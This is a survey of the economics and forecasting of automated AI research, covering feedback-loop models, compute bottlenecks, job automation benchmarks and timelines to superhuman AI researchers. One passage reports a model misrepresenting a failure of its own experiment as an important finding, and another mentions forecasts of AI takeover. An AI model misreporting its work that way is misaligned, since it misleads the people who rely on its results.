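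To allow for errors in all the inputs, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from plausible ranges. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of them. Tadepalli warns that this figure isn't the probability of an explosion, because the ranges were chosen to span the published evidence and the data come from past AI development. A more reliable result is that efficiency had the lower return in 80 per cent of the simulations. Better data on efficiency would also help most, since existing estimates of its progress differ by a factor of about ten.

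### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask how much each improvement in AI must raise research productivity for acceleration to sustain itself. They measure improvement in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. With training compute fixed, gaining one point requires algorithms about 15 per cent more efficient. They estimate that algorithmic efficiency has grown about as fast as research effort, so finding those algorithms takes about 15 per cent more effort. Each one-point gain must therefore raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent to sustain the acceleration.

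Their rough estimate of the actual gain is 9 per cent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out with Claude Code in February 2025. Over roughly that period, AI's effect on the productivity of Anthropic's researchers went from almost nothing to the fourfold gain in the company's survey. A gain of 9 per cent per point compounds to about fourfold over 16 points, while 15 per cent would have compounded to more than ninefold.

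Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the true gain further below the threshold. But they think each point now helps more than it used to. Anthropic's staff have since informally reported a twelvefold gain from internal models. If productivity really tripled, from fourfold to twelvefold, while the models gained fewer than about eight points, those points met the threshold. The public doesn't know how many points the internal models gained, and both productivity figures are self-reports.

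An acceleration could also start and then stop. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "growth spurt", in which AI rapidly improves one part of model training but not another, and the slower part then limits the whole run. Some parts also have little room to improve. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

### When compute is fixed

So far, L has stood for all research inputs, but researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Economists often combine two inputs with a formula that has a constant elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. With equal weights, research effort is

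F = [½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where K is compute for experiments and L is research labour. Set both to 1 at the start, so that F is also 1, and then let labour grow while compute stays fixed. If σ is below 1, the labour term shrinks towards zero and F can never exceed 2^(σ/(1−σ)). With σ = 0.7, that limit is about 5.

| Elasticity σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
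|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |

Small differences in σ hardly matter if a company's labour grows tenfold, but they matter greatly if it grows a millionfold. The limit also applies to research effort, and progress would rise by less than effort does. With λ = 0.6, five times the effort makes software improve only 2.6 times as fast, and this pace then falls as ideas get harder to find. For any σ below 1, an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as software improves. In that case, even a human team of constant size could eventually cause an explosion. Whitfill and Wu (2025) find this implausible in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

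Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett rely on a limit of this kind in their Epoch AI essay on broad automation. While software was improving quickly, compute for experiments grew alongside the number of researchers, so nobody can tell from that history how fast software would have improved with more researchers but no more chips. If research needs both inputs and neither can easily replace the other, a software-driven acceleration ends when compute runs short.

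Economic models of AI often set σ between 0.5 and 0.67, according to Tadepalli. Those values are based on how easily capital replaces labour across the economy, which may have little to do with how easily careful thought replaces experiments in an AI laboratory.

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to changes in wages and compute prices between 2014 and 2024. When wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company that can easily replace researchers with compute will buy much more compute per researcher. If the price of compute halves relative to wages, a σ of 0.7 means the company will use about 1.6 times as much compute per researcher, and a σ of 2.58 means about six times as much.

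They got opposite answers from two versions of the estimate. When they measured compute directly, σ was 2.58, so labour could easily make up for a shortage of compute. The other version counts how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its best model. These experiments need more compute as models grow, and σ came out at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

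The data can't settle which is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption holds constant the number of large experiments a company could run, which the second version is supposed to study. They acknowledge that the second version's estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

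### Making experiments go further

The two versions differ over whether better software reduces the compute that experiments need. Forethought argues that it does, because if better algorithms let researchers train a model as good as GPT-3 on a laptop, anyone with a laptop could run experiments at that level. In Whitfill and Wu's second version this doesn't help, because the same algorithms also improve the company's best model, and a test at that level still takes as much compute as before. The answer depends heavily on how well small experiments predict the behaviour of large models. OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute, which is some evidence that small experiments can be informative.

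More research labour can also save compute directly. Automated researchers could look for bugs before a run starts, choose experiments more carefully and stop each one as soon as the result is clear. In TasteVal, Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much compute as the best human experts, which supports this part of the reply. In the formula, making compute twice as productive doubles the limit, from 5 to 10 when σ is 0.7.

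But choosing experiments better can eliminate only the wasted runs. Karpathy's agent kept about one edit in 35, so with perfect foresight it would have needed about one thirty-fifth as many runs. Reducing the compute each experiment needs could help more. If every improvement in software reduces that compute in the same proportion, K effectively rises along with L, the limit disappears, and the outcome depends on λ and β again.

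Training runs are another possible bottleneck, because they may take months however quickly researchers find ideas. Forethought replies that a company could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. If algorithms became 30 times as efficient, a company could finish a two-month run in a third of the time and still train a model with ten times as much effective compute. The company would give up some quality for speed, so this bottleneck should delay an acceleration even if it doesn't prevent one.

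### Feedback through chips and money

In practice, compute wouldn't stay fixed, because AI could also help design better chips, and the revenue from better AI could pay for more of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors whose discoveries help one another, along with an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research.

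Two sectors that improve each other can sustain an acceleration that neither could sustain alone. In an invented example, making software 10 per cent better raises the amount it improves each year by only 7 per cent, so its percentage growth slows. Chip design works the same way. But if a 10 per cent improvement in each sector also adds 4 per cent to the other's yearly progress, then when both are 10 per cent better, each makes about 11 per cent more progress a year, and percentage growth accelerates.

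Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation, based on trends in AI progress, in which AI automates all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors. Growth in the simulation becomes infinite, a singularity, within six years. As in the simpler model, this is best read as extremely fast growth until something outside the equations stops it.

The six years are counted from full automation of software research, which no company has achieved, so the result isn't a forecast for six years from now. The result also requires some automation elsewhere and enough of the extra output to be invested in research. It holds despite bottlenecks from tasks that AI can't yet do only if automation of those tasks advances fast enough, which is disputed.

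The economic loop also depends on data centres and factories. Cunningham and colleagues expect such loops to be slower than the software loop, and note that investment in compute can't grow faster than the economy forever. They also point to political resistance. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects.

These slower loops may still be more likely than the software loop to sustain an acceleration. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* estimates the chance that each loop could do so by itself at about 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production. These estimates are judgements, but they show why a slower acceleration that includes chips could still happen even if compute limits software progress.

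### Lambert's case for "lossy" self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, accepts that models are becoming central to AI development, but he expects progress to be closer to linear than exponential. In *Lossy self-improvement*, published there in March 2026, he argues that some of the gain is lost in each round of AI helping to improve AI, and that these losses grow as companies add more agents and compute.

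First, the research that agents can automate is too narrow. They are good at improving one score, whereas a leading model has to do many things well at once. Lambert thinks more than 90 per cent of the difficulty of post-training comes from gaining the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance, especially without damaging other abilities. He also remembers the excitement about AutoML, a set of methods for automatically finding better model designs, when he was a doctoral student between 2017 and 2022, but says it never changed his job.

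Second, adding agents brings diminishing returns. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, but few people can make good use of 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Agents built on similar models also tend to produce similar ideas, as they did in Anthropic's automated alignment study.

Third, people decide who gets compute. Lambert doubts that any company would give agents billions of dollars' worth of compute to run experiments from start to finish on their own.

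In the feedback model, these losses slow progress but don't necessarily stop it from accelerating. Suppose half of all automated research is wasted, whatever the number of agents. If λ is 0.6, software improves 66 per cent as fast as it would without the waste. But if β is 0.5, each doubling of software quality still multiplies the growth rate by 1.07, the same as without the waste. With these values, the acceleration ends only if the wasted share keeps growing. If the returns to extra agents fell fast enough to make λ 0.4, each doubling would multiply the growth rate by 0.93, and progress would slow.

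Lambert claims that the losses grow, so he could be right. But he gives no measurements of how fast they grow, and the historical estimates of r already include some of the same losses, because human researchers also duplicate work, compete for compute and find that complex systems get harder to improve. His argument therefore works only if automated research suffers from these problems more than human research did. That is plausible because copies of one model think more alike than different people do.

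The strongest answer to Lambert's other two reasons is a reader's comment on his earlier Interconnects essay, *State of play of AI progress*. In it, Lambert criticised *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which automated research leads to superhuman AI within a few years. He argued that AI research is messy and depends on intuition about data, so faster coding wouldn't speed it up nearly enough.

The reader replied that the scenario doesn't depend on coding alone. In *AI 2027*, superhuman coders make research about five times as fast. Without AI's help, people would need about five years to get from those coders to AI that beats people at all of AI research, including the messy parts. With the fivefold speedup, this would take about one year. The reader thought a threefold speedup was more realistic, which would mean about 20 months. Once AI reached that level, people would no longer have to think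 of tasks for the agents or supervise them, so the limits on human attention that Lambert describes would not apply.

This answer is convincing about what would follow full automation, but most of the argument depends on the five-year figure, which is a guess. If people would need 30 years to automate intuition about research, a threefold speedup would still leave ten years. The answer also doesn't address Lambert's point about compute, because a company could have superhuman researchers and still refuse to give them most of its chips.

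In a September 2026 post quoted in *Lessons from Nathan Lambert*, Lambert wrote that he now expects the cycle of designing and testing experiments to become ten times faster in the near future, "but not hypothesis generation and intuition building". Lossy self-improvement "remains my baseline", he added. He and his critics now agree about much of the experimental work and disagree mainly about how soon models will learn to choose what to investigate. The models tested in TASTE and SnyderBench were still worse at this than experienced researchers.

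## How automation across ordinary jobs compares

Faster AI research does little for the rest of the economy until people use the resulting models for other work. In a 2025 Epoch AI essay, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued that AI will create most of its value in this other work, even after it becomes better than people at research. They disagreed with the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who had all ranked research at or near the top of AI's expected benefits.

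They use "research" to mean all organised research and development, from new drugs to new chips, of which AI development is a small part. They accept that a technology that automated all this research and nothing else would add at least a few percentage points to yearly economic growth, but they claim that the same technology would add more by doing ordinary jobs.

### What research has contributed to growth

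American labour productivity, or output per hour worked, grew by about 1.9 per cent a year between 1988 and 2022. Erdil and Barnett attribute about half of that growth to businesses giving each worker more equipment, and only about 20 per cent, or 0.4 percentage points a year, to private and public research. Better management, practice on the job and the spread of existing know-how explain much of the rest.

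Erdil and Barnett's rule is to automate whatever currently costs the most, which favours work in general over research, because Americans spend about 20 times as much on it. By their estimate, 10 per cent more labour raises output by about 6 per cent, while 10 per cent more research raises it by only about a fifth as much. Businesses also have less incentive to automate research, because a firm that makes a discovery shares much of the benefit with everyone who copies it, whereas a firm that automates its call centre keeps the savings.

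But these figures imply that when AI workers are scarce, they add more output in research. Ten per cent more labour costs 20 times as much as 10 per cent more research labour, yet adds only about five times as much output. The table extends this comparison to larger numbers of AI workers, assuming that each is as productive as a person and that multiplying labour by k multiplies output by k^0.6. For research, the exponent is either 0.12, which matches Erdil and Barnett's main estimate, or 0.3, which they derive from a 2020 paper by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. That paper assumes that research causes all growth in productivity beyond what extra labour and equipment explain.

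| AI workers added, relative to the human workforce | Output gain if all do ordinary work | If all do research (0.12) | If all do research (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 3 per cent | 9 per cent | 23 per cent |
| 100 per cent | 52 per cent | 44 per cent | 149 per cent |
| 500 per cent | 193 per cent | 74 per cent | 299 per cent |

Ordinary work overtakes research once there are about three-quarters as many AI workers as human ones if we use the lower exponent, but only once AI workers outnumber people 18 to 1 if we use the higher one. Both research columns are too optimistic, because research also needs laboratories, trials and computers, and its benefits take years to arrive. Even so, Erdil and Barnett may be right about where most of AI's value will eventually come from but wrong about where AI is most useful first.

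The historical figures may also understate what cheap research could do. They come from a time when every project needed highly paid people, so nobody knows what would happen if research labour cost almost nothing. But companies presumably funded their most promising projects first, so the ones they skipped may be worth less.

### What a medical scientist does

Erdil and Barnett also argue that research jobs are harder to automate than they look. They took the tasks of a medical scientist from the O*NET job catalogue and judged which need only abstract reasoning, such as writing, mathematics or coding. The importance scores in the table come from O*NET.

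| Importance | Task | Abstract reasoning alone? |
|---|---|---|
| 92 | Handling toxic materials safely | No |
| 91 | Evaluating the effects of drugs, gases, pesticides and microbes | No |
| 87 | Planning and directing studies of disease | No |
| 87 | Preparing and analysing tissue and cell samples | No |
| 82 | Standardising drug doses and manufacturing procedures | Yes |
| 78 | Developing methods and instruments for medical use | No |
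| 78 | Teaching medicine and laboratory procedures | Yes |
| 77 | Studying human and animal health | No |
| 75 | Writing journal articles | Yes |
| 75 | Writing grant applications | Yes |
| 73 | Investigating how diseases start and spread | No |
| 70 | Using equipment such as electron microscopes | No |
| 67 | Working with health departments and industry on safety standards | Yes |
| 60 | Advising doctors, educators and other researchers | Yes |

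Only 6 of the 14 tasks need abstract reasoning alone, and just one of those is among the five most important. The other eight require manual work, specialised equipment, or the ability to coordinate with colleagues and keep a long project on track. Erdil and Barnett argue that an AI able to do all of this could also do most other jobs, so they expect AI to take over a large share of ordinary work before it can fully take over research.

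The argument is much stronger for medicine than for AI development. In the data-filter example, the research lead, scientist and engineers did all their work at a computer, and the only physical task was replacing a failed chip. AI research still requires coordination and long projects, but agents have improved quickly at long projects since 2025.

Mistakes are also less of a problem in AI research. Karpathy's agent could discard 34 of every 35 edits and still make progress, because it tested each one before keeping it. An accountant who got that share of tax returns wrong would lose their clients, so an unreliable model can be useful in research before anyone would trust it with a client's taxes.

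Erdil and Barnett expect that a shortage of compute would soon stop software from improving itself, which gives them another reason to doubt that automated AI research will advance rapidly. If they are wrong about compute, the historical contribution of research is a poor guide to the future, because no earlier kind of research produced more researchers.

### The limit on automating one sector

Suppose an economy has 100 workers, 2 of whom write software, and every product needs software and other work in fixed proportions. If AI writes all the software for free, the two programmers can move to the other work, which then has 100 people instead of 98, so output rises by about 2 per cent.

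In general, if a sector makes up a share x of the economy, automating it completely multiplies output by at most

1 / (1 − x)

On the blog Windows on Theory, Barak applies Amdahl's law to a whole economy. If software makes up 2 per cent of the economy (x = 0.02), automating it perfectly would add only about 2 per cent to output. If cognitive work makes up 30 per cent, automating all of it would add about 43 per cent.

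The limit is looser if an abundant product can partly replace other things, as when a company uses more software to manage with fewer warehouses. Jones and Tonetti allow for this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. They keep the amount of other work fixed, so the programmers in the example would not move to new jobs, and find that output grows by a factor of

(1 / (1 − x))^(σ/(1−σ))

This equals the simple formula when σ is one half. The next table gives their results for software and for cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy.

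| Elasticity σ | Gain from free software (x = 2 per cent) | Gain from free cognitive work (x = one third) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7 per cent | 14 per cent |
| 0.5 | 2 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 0.75 | 6 per cent | 238 per cent |

For software, the gain is small in every row. For cognitive work, the result depends so heavily on σ that the formula is of little use without a good estimate of σ. Even if spread over ten years, a 50 per cent gain would add about 4 percentage points to annual growth, roughly double the usual growth rate of American output per person.

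Research can escape the limit because its results make other sectors more productive. Suppose AI research makes up 0.1 per cent of the economy. Doing it for free would raise output by only 0.1 per cent. But if the resulting models raise productivity in the rest of the economy by 1 per cent a year, output is more than 10 per cent higher after a decade. The research sectors in Davidson and colleagues' growth model are linked in a similar way.

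This escape depends on other sectors using the new models, so automated AI research can't bring large economic gains without some horizontal automation. But in a review of economic models, Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth on its own. If robots ran the factories that make robots, each generation of robots could build a larger next generation, and the number of human workers would no longer limit output. Automating research would speed up this change but might not cause it alone.

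### Tasks that hold everything else back

Full automation of production is a long way off, and Jones and Tonetti focus mainly on the period before it. They treat the economy as a chain in which every task is essential, so the tasks that improve most slowly, or weak links, hold back the rest.

Jones and Tonetti argue that the main benefit of automation comes after the machine takes over. When a machine first becomes cheap enough to replace a worker, the two cost about the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. But the machine then improves much faster than a person would. They estimate that machines' productivity at a task grows at least 5 percentage points a year faster than people's. If businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, American productivity would have grown very little since then, apart from the growth due to extra labour and equipment.

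Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33 per cent of tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023. The share left to people fell from 67 to 19 per cent, halving about every 40 years. They got these shares by asking ChatGPT, and they call this the weak link in their results.

Barak also considers a faster scenario for AI, in which the share of tasks longer than a given length is inversely proportional to that length. Each doubling of AI's time horizon then halves the share of tasks it can't do. With a doubling every six months, AI would go from doing half of an industry's tasks to doing 97 per cent in two years, about 80 times faster than the historical rate. Barak calls the assumption extremely aggressive, partly because it ignores how long businesses take to adopt new tools.

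In Jones and Tonetti's simulation, automation stays close to its historical rate, which explains much of the slow acceleration in growth. Output per person is 19 per cent higher after 40 years than it would have been with constant growth. In a second version, AI also makes research 25 per cent more productive at the start, on top of the automation already in the model. Output per person is then 22 per cent higher after 20 years, compared with 4 per cent without the boost to research.

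So even in a model known for its slow growth, faster research matters a great deal. But the 25 per cent figure is arbitrary and applies to research throughout the economy. Automated AI research would have this effect only if it also sped up research on drugs, materials and machines.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, output per person is nearly the same for 75 years whether people always do 3 per cent of tasks or machines eventually do everything. Their examples of tasks that might always need people include running a kindergarten class and looking after a confused patient with dementia through the night. If people keep that 3 per cent, growth eventually falls to 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which the model assumes people improve, whereas full automation makes growth explode. The 75-year result relies on machines taking over tasks at something like their past pace, which people who expect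 rapid progress in AI dispute.

### How well models do ordinary work

Epoch AI's staff tested whether six models could do their jobs (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The 11 tasks included designing graphics, writing short research reports, building interactive data tools and planning research. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much information as a new employee would have, and one attempt with no human help.

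Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best. On average, their work met 65 per cent of the requirements that Epoch AI sets for its employees, but Epoch AI would have rejected every piece or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it. The unmet requirements may also include the hardest parts of the work.

In one task, Astra ran a small experiment on other models but set the limit on the length of their answers too low, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. Astra then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models' abilities. Although Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's simpler style, it designed a graphic with so much information that readers would have struggled to find the point.

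The models were better at clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. Hong and colleagues dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates making basic charts in its daily work. In November 2026, Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* reported tests of both models and four others. None of the six met the standard for employees, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

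A research organisation's work isn't typical of the economy, so tests on other jobs are a useful comparison. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives results for the Remote Labor Index, which consists of freelance projects such as architectural drawings, animations and web applications. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the index has 240 projects worth $144,000 in total, an average of $600 each. Human judges compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered, and count it as a success only if it is at least as good.

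| Best or notable model | Projects done at least as well as a professional |
|---|---|
| Best agent at launch, October 2025 | 2.5 per cent |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3 per cent |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3 per cent |
| Claude Fable 5, July 2026 | 16.1 per cent |

Clark (2026) notes in *Import AI 464* that the best result rose more than sixfold in about nine months. Part of the gain came from better software around the models. The best agent still failed to match the professional on five of every six projects.

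A high score wouldn't mean AI could replace freelancers altogether. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in such benchmarks are well defined and mostly self-contained. A freelance architect also has to find clients, work out what they want and revise the drawings when they change their minds.

Fable 5.2 already costs too much to be worth using for many tasks, according to Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. They expect AI's effects to become even more uneven. Their benchmark leaves out industries such as government and real estate in favour of fields such as chip design, law and biology, where they think the best models are most valuable. If they are right, improving the best model may do little for many occupations until its price falls.

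### How far AI has spread beyond engineering

Agent use has spread faster than these results might suggest. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), the company's average engineer was using Codex, its coding agent, for most of their AI work by December 2025. OpenAI's lawyers, finance staff and recruiters reached the same point around April 2026, and they switched more quickly once they began.

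From August 2025 to early June 2026, the number of non-developers using Codex grew 137-fold among individual users and 189-fold in organisations other than OpenAI. These multiples look large partly because few non-developers used Codex at the start. Within OpenAI, where many already did, the number grew 12-fold. OpenAI sells Codex, so it had a good reason to publicise the growth.

Some of this growth is still software work. More than a quarter of what business staff at OpenAI did with Codex was engineering or coding, such as automating a finance calculation that would once have needed a programmer. AI can therefore change an ordinary job by adding tasks to it, without taking over the old ones.

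OpenAI's staff had easy access to agents and colleagues who understood them, so four months is probably close to the shortest delay any company could manage. Most businesses have yet to show a financial benefit. Linford (2026), in *Margins stay flat outside big tech as workers gain leverage*, describes an analysis of 493 companies outside the seven largest technology firms by the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo. It finds that neither their profit margins nor their inflation-adjusted revenue per worker has grown.

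Revenue per worker is also a rough test for job losses. If a company replaced a tenth of its staff with AI and kept the same revenue, its revenue per worker would rise by 11 per cent. A flat average is evidence against replacement on that scale across these companies, though there could still be losses in particular occupations. Competition could also keep revenue per worker flat by pushing prices down, which would pass the benefit to customers.

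Economists disagree about how large the gains will be. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate by Daron Acemoglu that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put it at 0.7. Barak quotes a Goldman Sachs forecast of about 1.5 points of extra growth. Over ten years, an extra 0.1 points a year would make the economy 1 per cent larger, and 1.5 points would make it 16 per cent larger.

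### Which kind of work AI is taking over first

Erdil and Barnett predicted that AI would transform ordinary jobs before it fully took over research. It has done neither yet, so their prediction could still come true. But parts of AI development are already much more automated than most ordinary work. Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's new code by May 2026, two months before the best agent reached 16 per cent on the Remote Labor Index.

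These two percentages measure different things, since an engineer chooses and checks the code, while the index requires a finished project. Erdil and Barnett expected extra compute, rather than AI doing research, to drive most AI progress over the coming years. The stronger evidence against this is the pace at Anthropic, where METR guesses that AI labour now causes most of the acceleration.

Erdil and Barnett look more accurate about complete jobs. Models showed similar weaknesses on Epoch AI's tasks and the tests of research taste. They struggled to design informative experiments and to notice when a result came from their own mistake. Managers, lawyers and doctors also make judgements without a clear score, so better judgement could help models become able to do an AI researcher's whole job and many other jobs at about the same time. AI might then automate ordinary office work soon after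 AI research, and physical work much later.

### How each kind of automation helps the other

Revenue from horizontal automation funds vertical automation. Suppose an AI company earns equal amounts from ten occupations and spends half its revenue on compute for research. If a better AI model lets it sell to five more occupations, it can buy 50% more compute. In the model of research with fixed compute, this would raise the ceiling on research effort by 50%, however many automated researchers the company already had. This is a small version of the economic loop in Davidson and colleagues' model.

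AI companies can buy more chips only if other companies can make them. Erdil and Barnett argue that to speed up chip production, AI would have to spread throughout the semiconductor supply chain, and probably well beyond it. It would have to do the work of miners, builders and factory technicians as well as chip designers. Forethought considers chip production the most likely of its three feedback loops to sustain an acceleration by itself, so the strongest feedback may depend on automating jobs outside the AI industry.

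AI can also learn things from use in the world that it can't learn from research inside a company. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that an isolated company of automated researchers would keep raising its benchmark scores without producing AI that was good at most other work. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

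The argument starts from the difference between code and other written records. Programs on the internet are finished work, so a model learns to write programs by learning to predict them, whereas a book about negotiation only describes the work. Reed writes that "There is no Github for closing a Series B", meaning there is no public archive of how startups negotiated their funding. Even a model that learned much more from each example would need some records of this kind to learn from.

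Simulations might supply the missing practice, but Reed gives two reasons to doubt it. Researchers need to know what good work looks like before they can score it, and some information exists only after people have made real choices. For example, a simulated market can't show whether customers will like a new product if nobody knows what those customers want. Reed also notes how much work current training takes. Mechanize, which builds practice environments, has described an engineer spending a week on each environment to fix a single failure in a leading model.

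Games are one place to check the argument. Reed says that Claude can write convincing advice about Dominion, a deck-building card game, but doesn't play it very well. Epoch AI has since tested models on Slay the Spire, a deck-building computer game. Within six months, the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning more than 90 per cent of games at the basic difficulty. At the highest difficulty of a 2026 sequel, GPT-6 Astra won 35 per cent of games, while top human players win about 95 per cent.

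Models have less information about the newer game, so this is some evidence that they can succeed without a large record of people's play. But a game has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a company could have trained its models on similar games. Lawyers' quick adoption of Codex suggests that skills carry over from coding to office work, though OpenAI had years of experience with lawyers using ChatGPT. Barak also observes that the best coding models learn from very general data and are often good at other tasks.

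Reed's argument applies least to AI research, because AI companies have detailed records of their own engineers' work and can test new ideas on their own chips. An AI company might therefore automate most of its research and still have a model that was mediocre at running a factory or negotiating a contract. The company would have to persuade manufacturers and law firms to use the model and share data about the results, or enter those industries itself. Paleka expects other jobs to change abruptly once companies focus on them, but under Reed's account each industry would take time to supply the experience the model needs. Hospitals and manufacturers with unusual data would then have more bargaining power than they may realise.

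## Forecasts of full automation and ways to track it

Forecasts of when AI development will be fully automated often refer to different events. OpenAI's target of March 2028 is for an automated researcher that works under human supervision. Clark sees a chance of 60 per cent or more that, by the end of 2028, there will be an AI system that could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved. He expects a proof of concept with a smaller model first, because leading models cost far more and depend on the work of many people.

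The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, gives the earliest prominent dates. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts two milestones. A company has a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) beats top experts at virtually all tasks, so it could automate all white-collar work. Mowshowitz uses the same definitions in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) but is a little less confident.

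| Forecast | Event | By | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Automated researcher under human supervision | March 2028 | None given (a target) |
| Clark | AI that could build its successor with no human involved | End of 2028 | 60 per cent or more |
| Lifland and colleagues | SAR | End of 2027 | "Likely", according to all the authors |
| Mowshowitz | SAR | End of 2027 | Not far below 50 per cent |
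| Lifland and colleagues | TED-AI | End of 2027 | 35–65 per cent |

Clark's event and SAR are the closest to full automation of AI development, but SAR is harder to reach. An AI system that needed three years to build a slightly better successor would satisfy Clark's definition but wouldn't be a SAR, because the best human team would be faster. Anyone who thinks SAR is likely by the end of 2027 should therefore think Clark's event is at least as likely by then.

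OpenAI could meet its target without either event, since its automated researcher would have supervisors. TED-AI covers the widest range of work, including that of lawyers and accountants as well as AI researchers.

Some forecasts that circulate alongside these are about a different outcome. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, sees a potential takeover by AI within 6 to 12 months. A takeover depends not only on how fast research goes but also on what AI systems would try to do and how well people could stop them.

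### The estimate behind the 2027 dates

METR's assessment of Anthropic was the biggest reason for the AI Futures Project's November update. Lifland and colleagues calculate from it that AI has made overall progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast. They take 80 per cent of METR's benchmark estimate, which was an increase of 0.9 over the old pace, to get an increase of about 0.7. In August, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 per cent chance of such a large speedup by November.

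They then extrapolated several trends to estimate when SAR will arrive. If research taste keeps improving at its recent rate, the estimate is July or September 2027, depending on how the calculation treats uncertainty. Anthropic's figures for the share of its research led by AI point to late 2027, and the speedups reported by staff point to mid-2028.

The group's full model also lets automation speed up later progress. When Lifland and colleagues keep only the simulations in which AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026, the median date for SAR is February 2027. The median is later if they also require progress to be 1.2 times as fast in May 2026.

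The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them rely on METR's very uncertain estimate or on Anthropic's reports about itself. The automation levels are also an unreliable basis for predicting when SAR will arrive, because they don't yet show any fully autonomous work to extrapolate from.

The group's dates have also moved a lot. It used to focus on the Automated Coder milestone, the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November, he and his co-authors expected SAR, a harder milestone, before mid-2028.

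One difficulty is choosing what to extrapolate. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge that nobody knows which time horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would. They prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up coding, by estimating how long the extra speed takes to double. If AI makes engineers three times as fast today, the extra speed is twice their original speed, so one doubling would make them five times as fast. This method avoids choosing a time horizon but still requires measuring the speedup.

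### What 25 researchers said in 2025

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four used to. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two at nonprofits. Field and colleagues found the participants through papers on self-improvement, conference workshops and personal contacts.

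Only about one in seven of the 182 people invited took part. Those who agreed had probably thought about the subject more than most, so the results shouldn't be read as a poll of the field.

Twenty of the 25 researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI gets better at coding, then takes over parts of research and finally runs whole research cycles. They disagreed about how long this would take and what would happen afterwards. Researchers at leading companies were more likely than academics to expect explosive growth.

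*What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) reports three explanations that interviewees gave for this divide. People who believe in the technology are more likely to join AI companies, company researchers see progress before the public does, and their employers have investors to impress. Seeing progress earlier is a reason to give company researchers' views more weight, and the other two explanations are reasons to give them less.

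Of the 21 interviewees with a clear view, 12 expected current scaling trends to continue until AI could match human AI researchers. But 16 of all 25 interviewees expressed doubts at some point about whether the gains would compound. The two views are compatible, because AI could replace researchers without making each round of progress faster than the last.

They also disagreed on whether governments should set "red lines" (thresholds that would trigger a strong response), though almost all favoured more transparency. Field points out that a precise threshold is easier to enforce but less well suited to an uncertain risk.

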